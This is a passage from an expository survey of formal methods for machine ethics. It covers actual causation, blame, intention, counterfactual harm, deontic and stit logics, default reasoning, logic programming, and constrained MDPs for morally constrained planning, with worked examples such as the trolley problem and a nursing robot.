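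Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation avoids this by letting us hold other variables at their actual values when we intervene. If we set $S=0$ but keep $B=0$, because Billy in fact didn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If both had thrown at once, neither throw would pass this test alone, but the two together would, so the definition counts each as part of a cause. Causes must also be minimal, so if Suzy sneezed as she threw, the sneeze isn't part of the cause.

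### Several principles on one model

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017) presents a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same causal model. Their robot IMMANUEL uses the library to explain moral verdicts to people. The causal model, called a "causal agency model", contains yes-or-no variables for the available actions and their consequences, equations linking these variables, a whole-number utility for each action and consequence, and a list of what the agent intends by each action. The software checks whether the formula for a principle is true in the model.

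HERA's utilitarian and double-effect tests are much like the later plan-based ones, but they apply to single actions. The double-effect test uses the but-for test to identify harmful means. In one example, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie. Double effect forbids it, even if lying is not bad in itself, because he would not have become healthy without the false belief.

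HERA's reliance on but-for causation also shows in an example where a crew can keep an overloaded boat afloat by throwing the heaviest passenger into the sea. If they don't, he and three others will drown. Double effect permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues' explanation is that throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death, since he would have drowned anyway. On the Halpern–Pearl definition it does, because he would have lived if the boat had stayed afloat with him on it. This better definition would not change the verdict, though, because in the model's equations the others survive because the boat floats, whether or not the man dies, so his death is still a side effect.

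*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Its models also list the people involved and record whom each action or consequence affects, for better or worse. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. It treats someone as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and helps bring about a goal. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. For example, if Bob amputates his leg to survive, he treats himself as a means, but also as an end because survival benefits him.

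In the switch version of the trolley problem, the man on the side track is not a means on this definition either. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader definition, on which an action treats everyone affected by its direct consequences as a means. On that definition, pulling the lever is forbidden because it treats the man as a means but not as an end. They let the modeller choose between the two definitions.

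The modeller's description of the goal matters just as much. Lindner and Bentzen reproduce Kant's prohibition of suicide by making death itself the goal, and death cannot benefit the person who dies. If they had instead entered relief from pain as the goal and recorded it as a benefit, their rule would have permitted the act.

HERA can also represent uncertainty about values. In a toy example, a robot is initially unsure whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. After it sees people praise a cake and condemn a killing, the probability it assigns to killing three people being permissible on utilitarian grounds falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But HERA's equations contain no uncertainty, so it cannot represent an action that only might cause harm.

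### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner put probabilities on the causal models themselves, so an agent can be unsure how the world works as well as what is true in it. Their degree of blameworthiness for an outcome $\varphi$ starts from how much more likely the chosen action $a$ made it than an alternative $a'$ would have:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\mid do(a))-P(\varphi\mid do(a'))\big)$$

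Here $do(a)$ means that we intervene to make the agent perform $a$. The formula then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The cost of an action is $c$, and $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger $N$ is, the less cost reduces the agent's blame. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives.

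In their example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever won't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull it has no blame for the five deaths and a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth. The table, which uses $N=10$, shows how this changes if pulling the lever is less reliable or has a cost to the agent.

| Sixth person's chance of dying if the agent pulls | Extra cost of pulling | Blame for doing nothing |
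|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.48 |

With $N=100$, a cost of 3 would reduce the blame only to about 0.78. The theory doesn't specify $N$, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to depend on the situation. They want to excuse someone who could have saved another person only by dying, and the formula does this if $N$ is barely above the cost of dying.

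A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may think a drug safe. In such cases Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probabilities the agent should have had instead of the agent's own.

The formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. If Suzy was certain that Billy would throw, her degree of blame for the broken bottle is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a man who poisons his victim when someone else is ready to make him shoot the victim if he doesn't. If the backup plan is certain to work, the poisoner's blameworthiness is 0, although he caused the death and intended it. They find this reasonable, partly because such certainty is unrealistic. The result is still strange, and it makes the number a poor measure of guilt by itself. In their account, moral responsibility also depends on causation and intention.

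Groups cause a related problem. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each has little blame for the collapse of the fish stocks, even though the group could have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using Chockler and Halpern's earlier measure of responsibility to divide the group's blame. In an 11–0 vote, that measure gives each voter a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one person's vote could change the result.

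### What an agent intends

HERA's modeller lists the agent's intentions by hand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive them from the agent's utilities and probabilities. Roughly, an agent does $a$ in order to affect an outcome $O$ if it would lose its reason for doing $a$ once $O$ was guaranteed to turn out the same way regardless. Formally, some alternative $a'$ in a reference set $R$ must then be at least as good:

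$$EU(a)\le\max_{a'\in R}EU(a';\,O\leftarrow o_a)$$

Here $o_a$ is the value that $O$ would have if the agent did $a$. Sometimes the agent would lose its reason to do $a$ only if several outcomes were guaranteed together, and the definition then uses the smallest such set. The agent intends a particular value of $O$ only if it considers that value possible and no other possible value is better. A surgeon whose patient dies therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

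In the switch case, the bystander would have no reason to pull the lever if the five were going to survive anyway, so their survival is intended. The man's death is not intended, because even if he were going to die anyway, the bystander would still need to pull the lever to save the five. In the "loop" variant, the side track rejoins the main one and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, the bystander intends the hit but not his death. If the model uses one variable for both, the bystander intends his death.

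What an agent intends also depends on the reference set of alternative actions. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and cites a textbook that describes the attempt to find one as "the road to hell". Testing for intention by supposing the outcome is guaranteed has nevertheless spread. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' version to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. The paper applies it to the reasons behind an algorithm's design.

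### Harming people who would have recovered

In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer one over the other. The paper argues that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of all patients.

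Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$, here no treatment. If the agent did $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\,U(y^*)-U(y)\}$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome under the default action. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. With survival worth 1 and death 0, the gain is 0.3 − 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for Treatment 2. Expected utility gives harm and benefit equal weight, so they subtract an extra penalty for harm:

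$$V=U-\lambda h$$

With $\lambda=1$, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on trial data, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Suppose an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the market's risk in place. If the assistant is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the trade, because it doesn't count losses that Alice would have suffered anyway as harm.

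Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action would give the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Their main theorem concerns "factual" objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome, and include ordinary rewards and scores learned from human feedback. They prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful action maximise the objective, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default and that the user cares to some extent about outcomes. Maximising $V$ with a positive $\lambda$ never leads to a strictly harmful action.

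The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. For an agent that already maximises the user's expected utility, the failure can only be a wrong choice between equally good actions, such as the two treatments.

Avoiding the failure also requires knowledge that experiments can't fully provide, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones recover, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. A trial would give this range for both treatments. The figures of 0 and 10% depend on further assumptions, such as that an allergy to Treatment 2 is independent of the ability to survive the disease. Outsiders face a similar limit in learning what an AI system expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that a system's behaviour narrows down what it could believe about the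 harm its decisions cause, so observers can infer those beliefs approximately.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens and colleagues' basic definition of harm uses but-for causation, so it has trouble with backup causes. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. On the basic definition, the heart attack did not harm him. Richens and colleagues also give a more general definition that can ignore selected causal paths, such as the one by which the heart attack prevents the cannonball from killing him. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose paths that produce the desired verdict.

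Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility. An action harms someone if the outcome has less utility for that person than the default, and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. Causation follows the Halpern–Pearl definition. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where a tip is the default, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

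Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Suppose Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, injuring him mildly. If its only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly, since the crash would have injured him more. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes this option and he is right, the harm was strict. Under this definition, the two sides disagree about which options belong in the model, and the definition doesn't settle that dispute.

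Richens and colleagues reply with an example in which an officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and another would have shot him if there had been one, so he would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer harmed him under Beckers and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to help. Holding a fact fixed in this way is also what makes Suzy a cause of the broken bottle, so it is hard to accept one verdict and reject the other without a further rule about which variables we may hold fixed.

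The two groups also disagree about the treatments. In an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and four-fifths of those would have survived with Treatment 2. By the same calculation, leaving patients untreated harms 46%.

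| Option | Patients who recover | Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | Patients harmed, compared with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor can avoid all harm by treating nobody. This is a serious problem for an agent that only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues' agent also counts recoveries, so it would prefer no treatment to Treatment 2 only if $\lambda$ were above 3. Richens and colleagues reject the 16% because a drug that works less well than another for some patients hasn't harmed them in the usual medical sense, which compares the drug with a placebo. A regulator asking whether a drug is dangerous needs the placebo comparison, but the family of a patient who died untreated will want to know what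 a competent doctor would have done.

Changing the baseline can also lead to circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and imagine three options:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients get outcome 1 and five-sixths get outcome 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5.
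- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths get outcome 3 and one-sixth get outcome 6.

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud propose calling a treatment harmful only if its average utility is lower than that of the current standard. This definition avoids the cycle and requires only ordinary trial data, but it can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2.

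The example is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues' agent, which weighs harms by size. If its baseline stays fixed, each option gets a single score, so the agent's preferences can't form a cycle. In medicine, though, the baseline usually changes when a new treatment becomes standard. All three tuberculosis options have the same average rank, 3.5. If utility equals rank, a harm-averse agent that used current practice as its baseline would therefore keep whichever option it started with.

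Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer the more general worry that such preferences are incoherent. They prove that expected counterfactual utility satisfies the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if each outcome's description includes what would have happened under the alternatives. If outcomes are described only by what actually happened, the same preferences can depend on which other options were available. A designer who wants a harm-averse robot to rank its actions consistently must therefore specify the alternatives and the baseline in advance.

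## Writing obligations in logic

Hospital staff will probably give a nursing robot rules rather than a table of utilities. For example, it must not speed in the corridors, and if it bumps into someone, it must stop and call for help. Deontic logic lets a program work out what follows from such rules. In the standard version, $Op$ means "it ought to be that $p$". An act is forbidden if its absence is obligatory, and permitted if it isn't forbidden.

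On the usual reading, which Warmke summarises in *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality*, $Op$ is true if $p$ holds in every ideal world. A world here is a complete way things could be, and in an ideal world everything is as it should be. $Op$ doesn't imply $p$, because the actual world may not be ideal. The reading also rules out conflicting duties, because if $Op$ and $O\neg p$ were both true, $p$ would have to be both true and false in the same ideal world.

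### Duties that follow a breach of duty

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that this logic handles badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his four sentences with their most natural translation, where $g$ means that Jones goes to help his neighbours and $t$ that he tells them he is coming:

1. Jones ought to go: $Og$.
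2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: $O(g\to t)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: $\neg g\to O\neg t$.
4. He doesn't go: $\neg g$.

The formulas are inconsistent, even though the sentences seem consistent. In every ideal world, Jones goes, and he tells the neighbours if he goes. So he tells them in every ideal world, which gives $Ot$. Since he doesn't go in the actual world, the third formula gives $O\neg t$, which contradicts $Ot$. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned from these premises could prove that any action is obligatory.

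Rewriting the third sentence as $O(\neg g\to\neg t)$ removes the contradiction but makes the sentence uninformative. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that starts with "if he doesn't go" is automatically true there. $O(\neg g\to t)$ is then also true, so Jones can't use the formula to decide what to do if he stays at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same problem in a case about a broken promise. Any robot can fail, and this logic gives no useful guidance to a robot that has just spilled water on a hospital floor, because the floor is dry in the ideal worlds.

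A common repair introduces a conditional obligation $O(q/p)$, which is true if $q$ holds in the best of the worlds where $p$ holds. Among the worlds where Jones stays at home, the best are those in which he doesn't announce a visit, and this doesn't clash with his duty to go. It is difficult to derive an actual duty from a conditional one. If the truth of $p$ alone makes $q$ obligatory, then a man who is going to kill his mother has a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. Many logicians therefore derive the duty only once $p$ is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any longer.

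This restriction works well for the spilled water, since the spill is settled and the robot must now warn people, but less well when a robot foresees its own failure. Suppose a delivery robot could still reach a ward on time but has committed itself to another job. Under the restriction, as long as the robot could still arrive on time, it has no duty to tell the ward that it isn't coming. Chisholm's own case is similar, because Jones would phone before setting out.

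Carmo and Jones (2002) treat a failure as settled once the agent has decided on it. A robot that has decided to deliver late then has an "actual" duty to send the message and an "ideal" duty to deliver on time and send no message. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent can't follow both duties, and that it is unclear which should guide action. The natural answer for a robot is to try to change the decision first and act on the actual duty only if that fails, but someone has to add this planning rule to the logic.

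### Choices and the futures they leave open

Standard deontic logic also has trouble distinguishing what would be good from what an agent should do. Suppose you have \$5 and can bet it on a coin toss, double or nothing. The best world for you is the one where you bet and end up with \$10, so in this logic it ought to be that you bet, whatever the odds. The example comes from John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), which Bartha reviewed in 2002.

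Horty's solution uses stit logic, where "stit" is short for "sees to it that". The logic represents time as a tree that branches towards the future, and each complete path through the tree is a history. At any moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories that are still possible into groups, one for each action. Taking an action $K$ rules out the histories outside $K$, but chance and other agents determine which history in $K$ comes about. The agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true in every history in $K$, so a gambler can see to it that they place a bet, but not that they win it, because winning depends on chance.

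Each history also has a value. One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and sometimes better. Horty's rule is that an agent ought to see to it that $A$ if every undominated action guarantees $A$:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \text{stit}: A]\quad\text{if and only if}\quad K\subseteq |A|\ \text{ for every undominated } K$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent and $|A|$ is the set of histories in which $A$ is true. Betting may leave you with \$10 or nothing, and not betting leaves you with \$5, so neither option dominates the other. You therefore have no duty to bet and no duty to refrain.

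In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used Horty's logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. They wrote this as a duty not to proceed unless the others have given way. It replaced an obvious translation, that each car ought to ensure that either it stays out of the junction or everyone else has given way to it. Under that translation, a car that is sliding on a wet road and can't stay out has a duty to make everyone else give way.

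They also object to the principle that a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. A car that brakes repeatedly can cause two cars behind it to collide. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so a car that need not refrain from facilitating such a collision is in effect allowed to facilitate it. However, an agent "sees to" an accident only if its action guarantees it, so this argument does not cover braking that merely makes a collision more likely, which is surely the usual case.

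The same work returns to what a robot should do after a breach. If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and you don't go today, Horty's logic doesn't always imply that you ought to go tomorrow. Your duties tomorrow are what all the actions undominated at that point guarantee, and after a bad choice today, that may no longer include the visit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty survives if every optimal action tomorrow includes the visit. A designer who wants a robot to make up for its failures therefore has to give making amends enough value.

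### Reading obligations from a decision model

Dominance rarely produces duties when outcomes are uncertain, because one unlikely disaster is enough to stop an otherwise much better action from dominating. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) therefore replaces dominance with expected value, in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. The quality of an action $K$ at a moment $m$ is

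$$Q(K)=\sum_{m'}P(m'\mid m)\,\max_{K'}Q(K')$$

where $m'$ ranges over the moments that may come next and $K'$ over the actions available there. If no further choices matter, $Q(K)$ is just the expected value of the histories in $K$. The agent ought to see to it that $A$ if every action with the highest quality guarantees $A$.

Suppose a nursing robot can carry medicine at high speed or at walking pace. Arriving early is worth 10 and arriving late 7. At walking pace it always arrives late but safely. At high speed it arrives early unless it hits a patient, which is worth −40.

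| Chance of a collision at high speed | Quality of high speed | Quality of walking pace | Duty by expected value | Duty by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 7.0 | Go at walking pace | None |
| 6% | 7.0 | 7.0 | None | None |
| 5% | 7.5 | 7.0 | Go at high speed | None |

Neither speed dominates the other in any row, because high speed may turn out better or much worse than low speed. When expected value determines the obligation, a small change in the risk turns a prohibition on speeding into a duty to speed.

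The formula for $Q$ closely resembles the Bellman equation, so a program can read obligations from a Markov decision process. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes the translation. The program starts from the initial state and unrolls the process into a tree, where each visit to a state becomes a moment and each available action becomes a group of histories. An action is optimal in the tree exactly when the action it translates is optimal in the process. The program can therefore compute the best policy and use model checking, an automatic search through the system's possible behaviour, to test whether a statement such as "with a probability of at least 0.95, the robot reaches the ward without a collision" is true under that policy. If it is, the robot has an obligation to bring it about.

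"Obligation" here means only what a robot must do to maximise its reward. A robot that perfectly maximises its reward therefore meets all its obligations, however badly someone chose the reward. The cleaning robot that went quiet beside a child only to get an obstacle out of its way would have an obligation to be quiet, and if full power earned a higher reward, it would have an obligation to be noisy instead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the logic isn't committed to any ethical framework, despite its name.

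The logic is more useful for finding mistakes in a reward. A designer can write down the duties a robot should have and test whether its reward produces them. Since a robot may have thousands of obligations, many of them trivial, such as starting from its starting state, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a routine that learns from a designer's feedback which ones are interesting. Makarova and Abbas instead impose a chosen obligation as a constraint on an agent that learns from reward. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) makes duties depend on what the agent believes, but doesn't yet give a full theory of how those duties change when beliefs change.

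### When one reason defeats another

People usually justify an action by giving a reason for it, and seldom by citing its expected value. If someone objects, they explain why that reason was stronger than the others. Horty formalised this reasoning with default rules, which have the form "if $X$, then normally $Y$". A default theory consists of the known facts, the default rules, and a ranking that gives some rules priority over others. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use Horty's system to filter the actions of a learning agent.

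Suppose a robot has promised to meet Anna at noon, sees a child drowning on the way, and can't both meet her and rescue the child. Besides these facts, it has two rules: if it has promised to meet someone, it should meet them, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. The rescue rule has priority.

To find out what it ought to do, the robot considers every set of rules it might act on. Horty calls such a set a scenario and defines four properties that a rule can have in it:

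- A rule is triggered if its condition follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
- It is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.
- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Both of the robot's rules are triggered in all four scenarios.

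| Rules in the scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Promise | Rescue | No |
| Promise | Rescue | Promise | None | No |
| Rescue | Promise | Promise | Rescue | Yes |
| Promise and rescue | Both | Promise | None | No |

The robot ought to rescue the child. Before it saw the child, the same theory would have implied that it ought to meet Anna, so a new fact has cancelled an earlier conclusion. This can't happen in ordinary deduction, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning defeasible when new information can cancel its conclusions.

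We can also add a rule that if the robot isn't going to meet someone as promised, it should tell them. Rescuing the child means not meeting Anna, which triggers the new rule, so the only proper scenario now contains the duties to rescue the child and to tell Anna. This gives the robot a sensible duty when it breaks a promise, without Chisholm's contradiction. But if there were no child and the robot simply missed the appointment, the fact that it didn't meet Anna would conflict with the promise rule, and that rule would no longer be binding. The robot would still have a duty to tell her, but its current obligations wouldn't show that it had broken one, so a designer who wants a record of the breach has to keep it separately.

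If neither rule had priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one with the promise and one with the rescue. Horty allows two readings of such a case. Either the robot has two conflicting duties, or it has a single duty to keep the promise or carry out the rescue. Baum and colleagues adopt the second reading, and their agent picks a proper scenario at random.

Rules in this system are ranked only in pairs, so weaker reasons never add up to a stronger one. Suppose a robot could save either one drowning child or three others, and its rescue rules all had equal priority. Choosing at random would leave the three to drown half the time. To prevent this, someone has to add a rule that favors saving more people.

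### Running the rules on a computer

Answer set programming is a common way to run rules that have exceptions. A programmer could write the robot's promise rule like this:

`ought(meet) :- promised(meet), not drowning(child).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the program can't derive what follows it. Software called a solver looks for answer sets, which are collections of statements that satisfy all the rules and in which some rule justifies each statement.

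Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, combined this method with an event calculus, a notation for which events happen when and which facts they start or end. They tested it on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. In one sample output, someone pushes group 3 onto section 2 of the main track at time 0. The train hits and kills the group at time 2 and stops, and the output records that this crash prevents one with group 1 on section 4. The output ends with `impermissible(push(group3, main(2)), 0)`. A reader can trace how the push leads to the harm and what role the harm plays in the rescue.

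They wanted the program, rather than the programmer, to do the moral reasoning. They argue that in many earlier systems the programmer had already built in the moral answer. Berreby and colleagues' *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017) extends the approach to various ethical theories. As with the tests for plans, someone still has to decide which outcomes count as bad.

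Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a step-by-step proof of a statement. Their language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The operators can be nested, so a robot can represent that Anna believes it intends to meet her. Their prover temporarily replaces statements about belief or obligation with simple symbols, passes the result to an ordinary prover, and then applies special rules for the operators in the replaced statements. They used the system both to build an agent that follows the doctrine and to check whether an existing agent's behaviour complies with it.

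This richer language includes first-order logic, in which no program can always determine that a statement doesn't follow from the premises, so a prover may search forever. A robot that relies on a prover needs a time limit and a safe action to take when the time runs out. Answer set programs over a fixed, finite list of objects and times always finish, but they can become very large. A rule with three variables has a million instances if each variable can stand for any of 100 objects.

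### Scale and degree

People who build learning agents often object that logic doesn't scale. Matthias Scheutz and Daniel Little give this some support in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their earlier methods, which combined norms written in temporal logic with learning from reward, had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. Neufeld and colleagues argue that rewards scale badly too, because assigning a number to every kind of violation is extremely tedious in a large environment with complex norms. They recommend defeasible deontic logic, which they consider both expressive and computationally feasible. The amount of computation a logic needs seems to depend largely on how expressive its language is, and a robot that only has to follow hospital rules may not need a language that can express nested beliefs.

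The objection that logic ignores degrees of harm is harder to answer. In standard deontic logic, causing a bruise and causing a death are both simply forbidden, and ranking the two prohibitions doesn't determine how many bruises are as bad as one death. Expected Act Utilitarianism takes amounts into account, but its conclusions are still all-or-nothing. The nursing robot must speed if the risk of collision is 5% and must not if it is 7%, although the better option is ahead by only half a point in each case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formal principle requires the good effects to outweigh the bad by a set amount, but the numbers have to come from outside the principle.

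When obligations are written in logic, other people can check the conclusions drawn from them. Finding a proof may take hours, but a small separate program can usually verify it quickly. Scheutz and Little point out that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when the norms conflict, whereas an agent that has only learned which actions earn the most reward has no norms to cite. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found problems with driving rules by deriving consequences from them, without putting a car on the road.

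This seems a good reason to use logic for a limited set of important duties and leave finer trade-offs to a numerical planner. But a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the robot's camera mistakes a floating jacket for a drowning child, the robot will have a valid proof that it ought to miss its appointment with Anna.

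## Moral constraints on planning under uncertainty

A proof that a car ought to slow down near a school only helps if the planner that sets the car's speed acts on it. The simplest way to make the planner do so is to penalize speeding in its reward.

Suppose a self-driving car can take a road fast, in 10 minutes, or slowly, in 16. Driving fast neglects a duty of care, and the designer has given it an expected penalty of 4, while driving slowly has no penalty. To combine time and penalties into one reward, the designer must decide how many minutes each unit of penalty is worth. At 1.4 minutes, the fast drive counts as 10 + 4 × 1.4 = 15.6 minutes, so the car always drives fast. At 1.6, it counts as 16.4 minutes, so the car always drives slowly. No exchange rate makes the car speed only occasionally, except that at exactly 1.5 the two speeds score equally and it could choose either.

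As with the cleaning robot, a higher task reward can outweigh an unchanged penalty. If a developer doubles the reward for saving time, a rate of 1.6 becomes 0.8 and the car starts speeding. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two similar reasons for keeping ethics out of the reward: small changes to a reward can have large and unpredictable effects, and combining ethics with the task in one reward means converting between things that may have no common measure.

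Their system therefore separates the two. A decision-making model, such as an MDP, describes the task and contains no ethics. An "ethical context" contains the moral information, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle $\rho$ then classifies each policy as moral or immoral, and the agent looks for the moral policy with the highest value:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

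This is closely related to the constrained Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in research on safe learning. The benchmark *MoralityGym* (2026) defines a constrained MDP as an ordinary MDP with one or more added cost functions, in which the agent maximises its expected reward using only policies that satisfy the constraints.

### Counting actions

To find the best moral policy, Svegliato and colleagues use linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum when the limits on it are also weighted sums. They describe a policy by its occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted by $\gamma$. The program is

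$$\max_\mu\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\mu(s',a)=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad\mu\ge 0$$

where $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

Under one policy, the cleaning robot uses full power on a clear landing and runs quietly when the child is there. If the landing is clear at the start and $\gamma=0.8$, the occupancy measures, which are expected discounted action counts, are 3.57 for full power and 1.43 for quiet running. They sum to $1/(1-0.8)=5$. Full power on a clear landing earns 10 and quiet running beside the child earns 0, so the total is 35.7, which matches the result of value iteration. The program recovers the policy by dividing the count for each action in a state by the total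 for that state.

A moral principle becomes one or more extra constraints on $\mu$. Because $\mu$ covers everything the agent will do, the constraints apply to the whole policy. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an ethical governor, which considers only the next action.

### Three constraints and the theories they are named after

Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because God commands or forbids it. In Svegliato and colleagues' version, the designer lists forbidden states, and the agent may never take an action that has any chance of leading to one:

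$$P(f\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and forbidden state } f$$

The cleaning robot could not meet this constraint if "child present" were a forbidden state, because even quiet cleaning draws the child onto the landing 5% of the time. The constraint is as absolute as divine command theory but otherwise has little in common with it, since it includes no commander and no commands to do anything. In the sample code on the npm page for *morality*, the researchers' software, a developer sets up `DivineCommandTheory` with the numbers 0, 4 and 10, which stand for squares on a grid.

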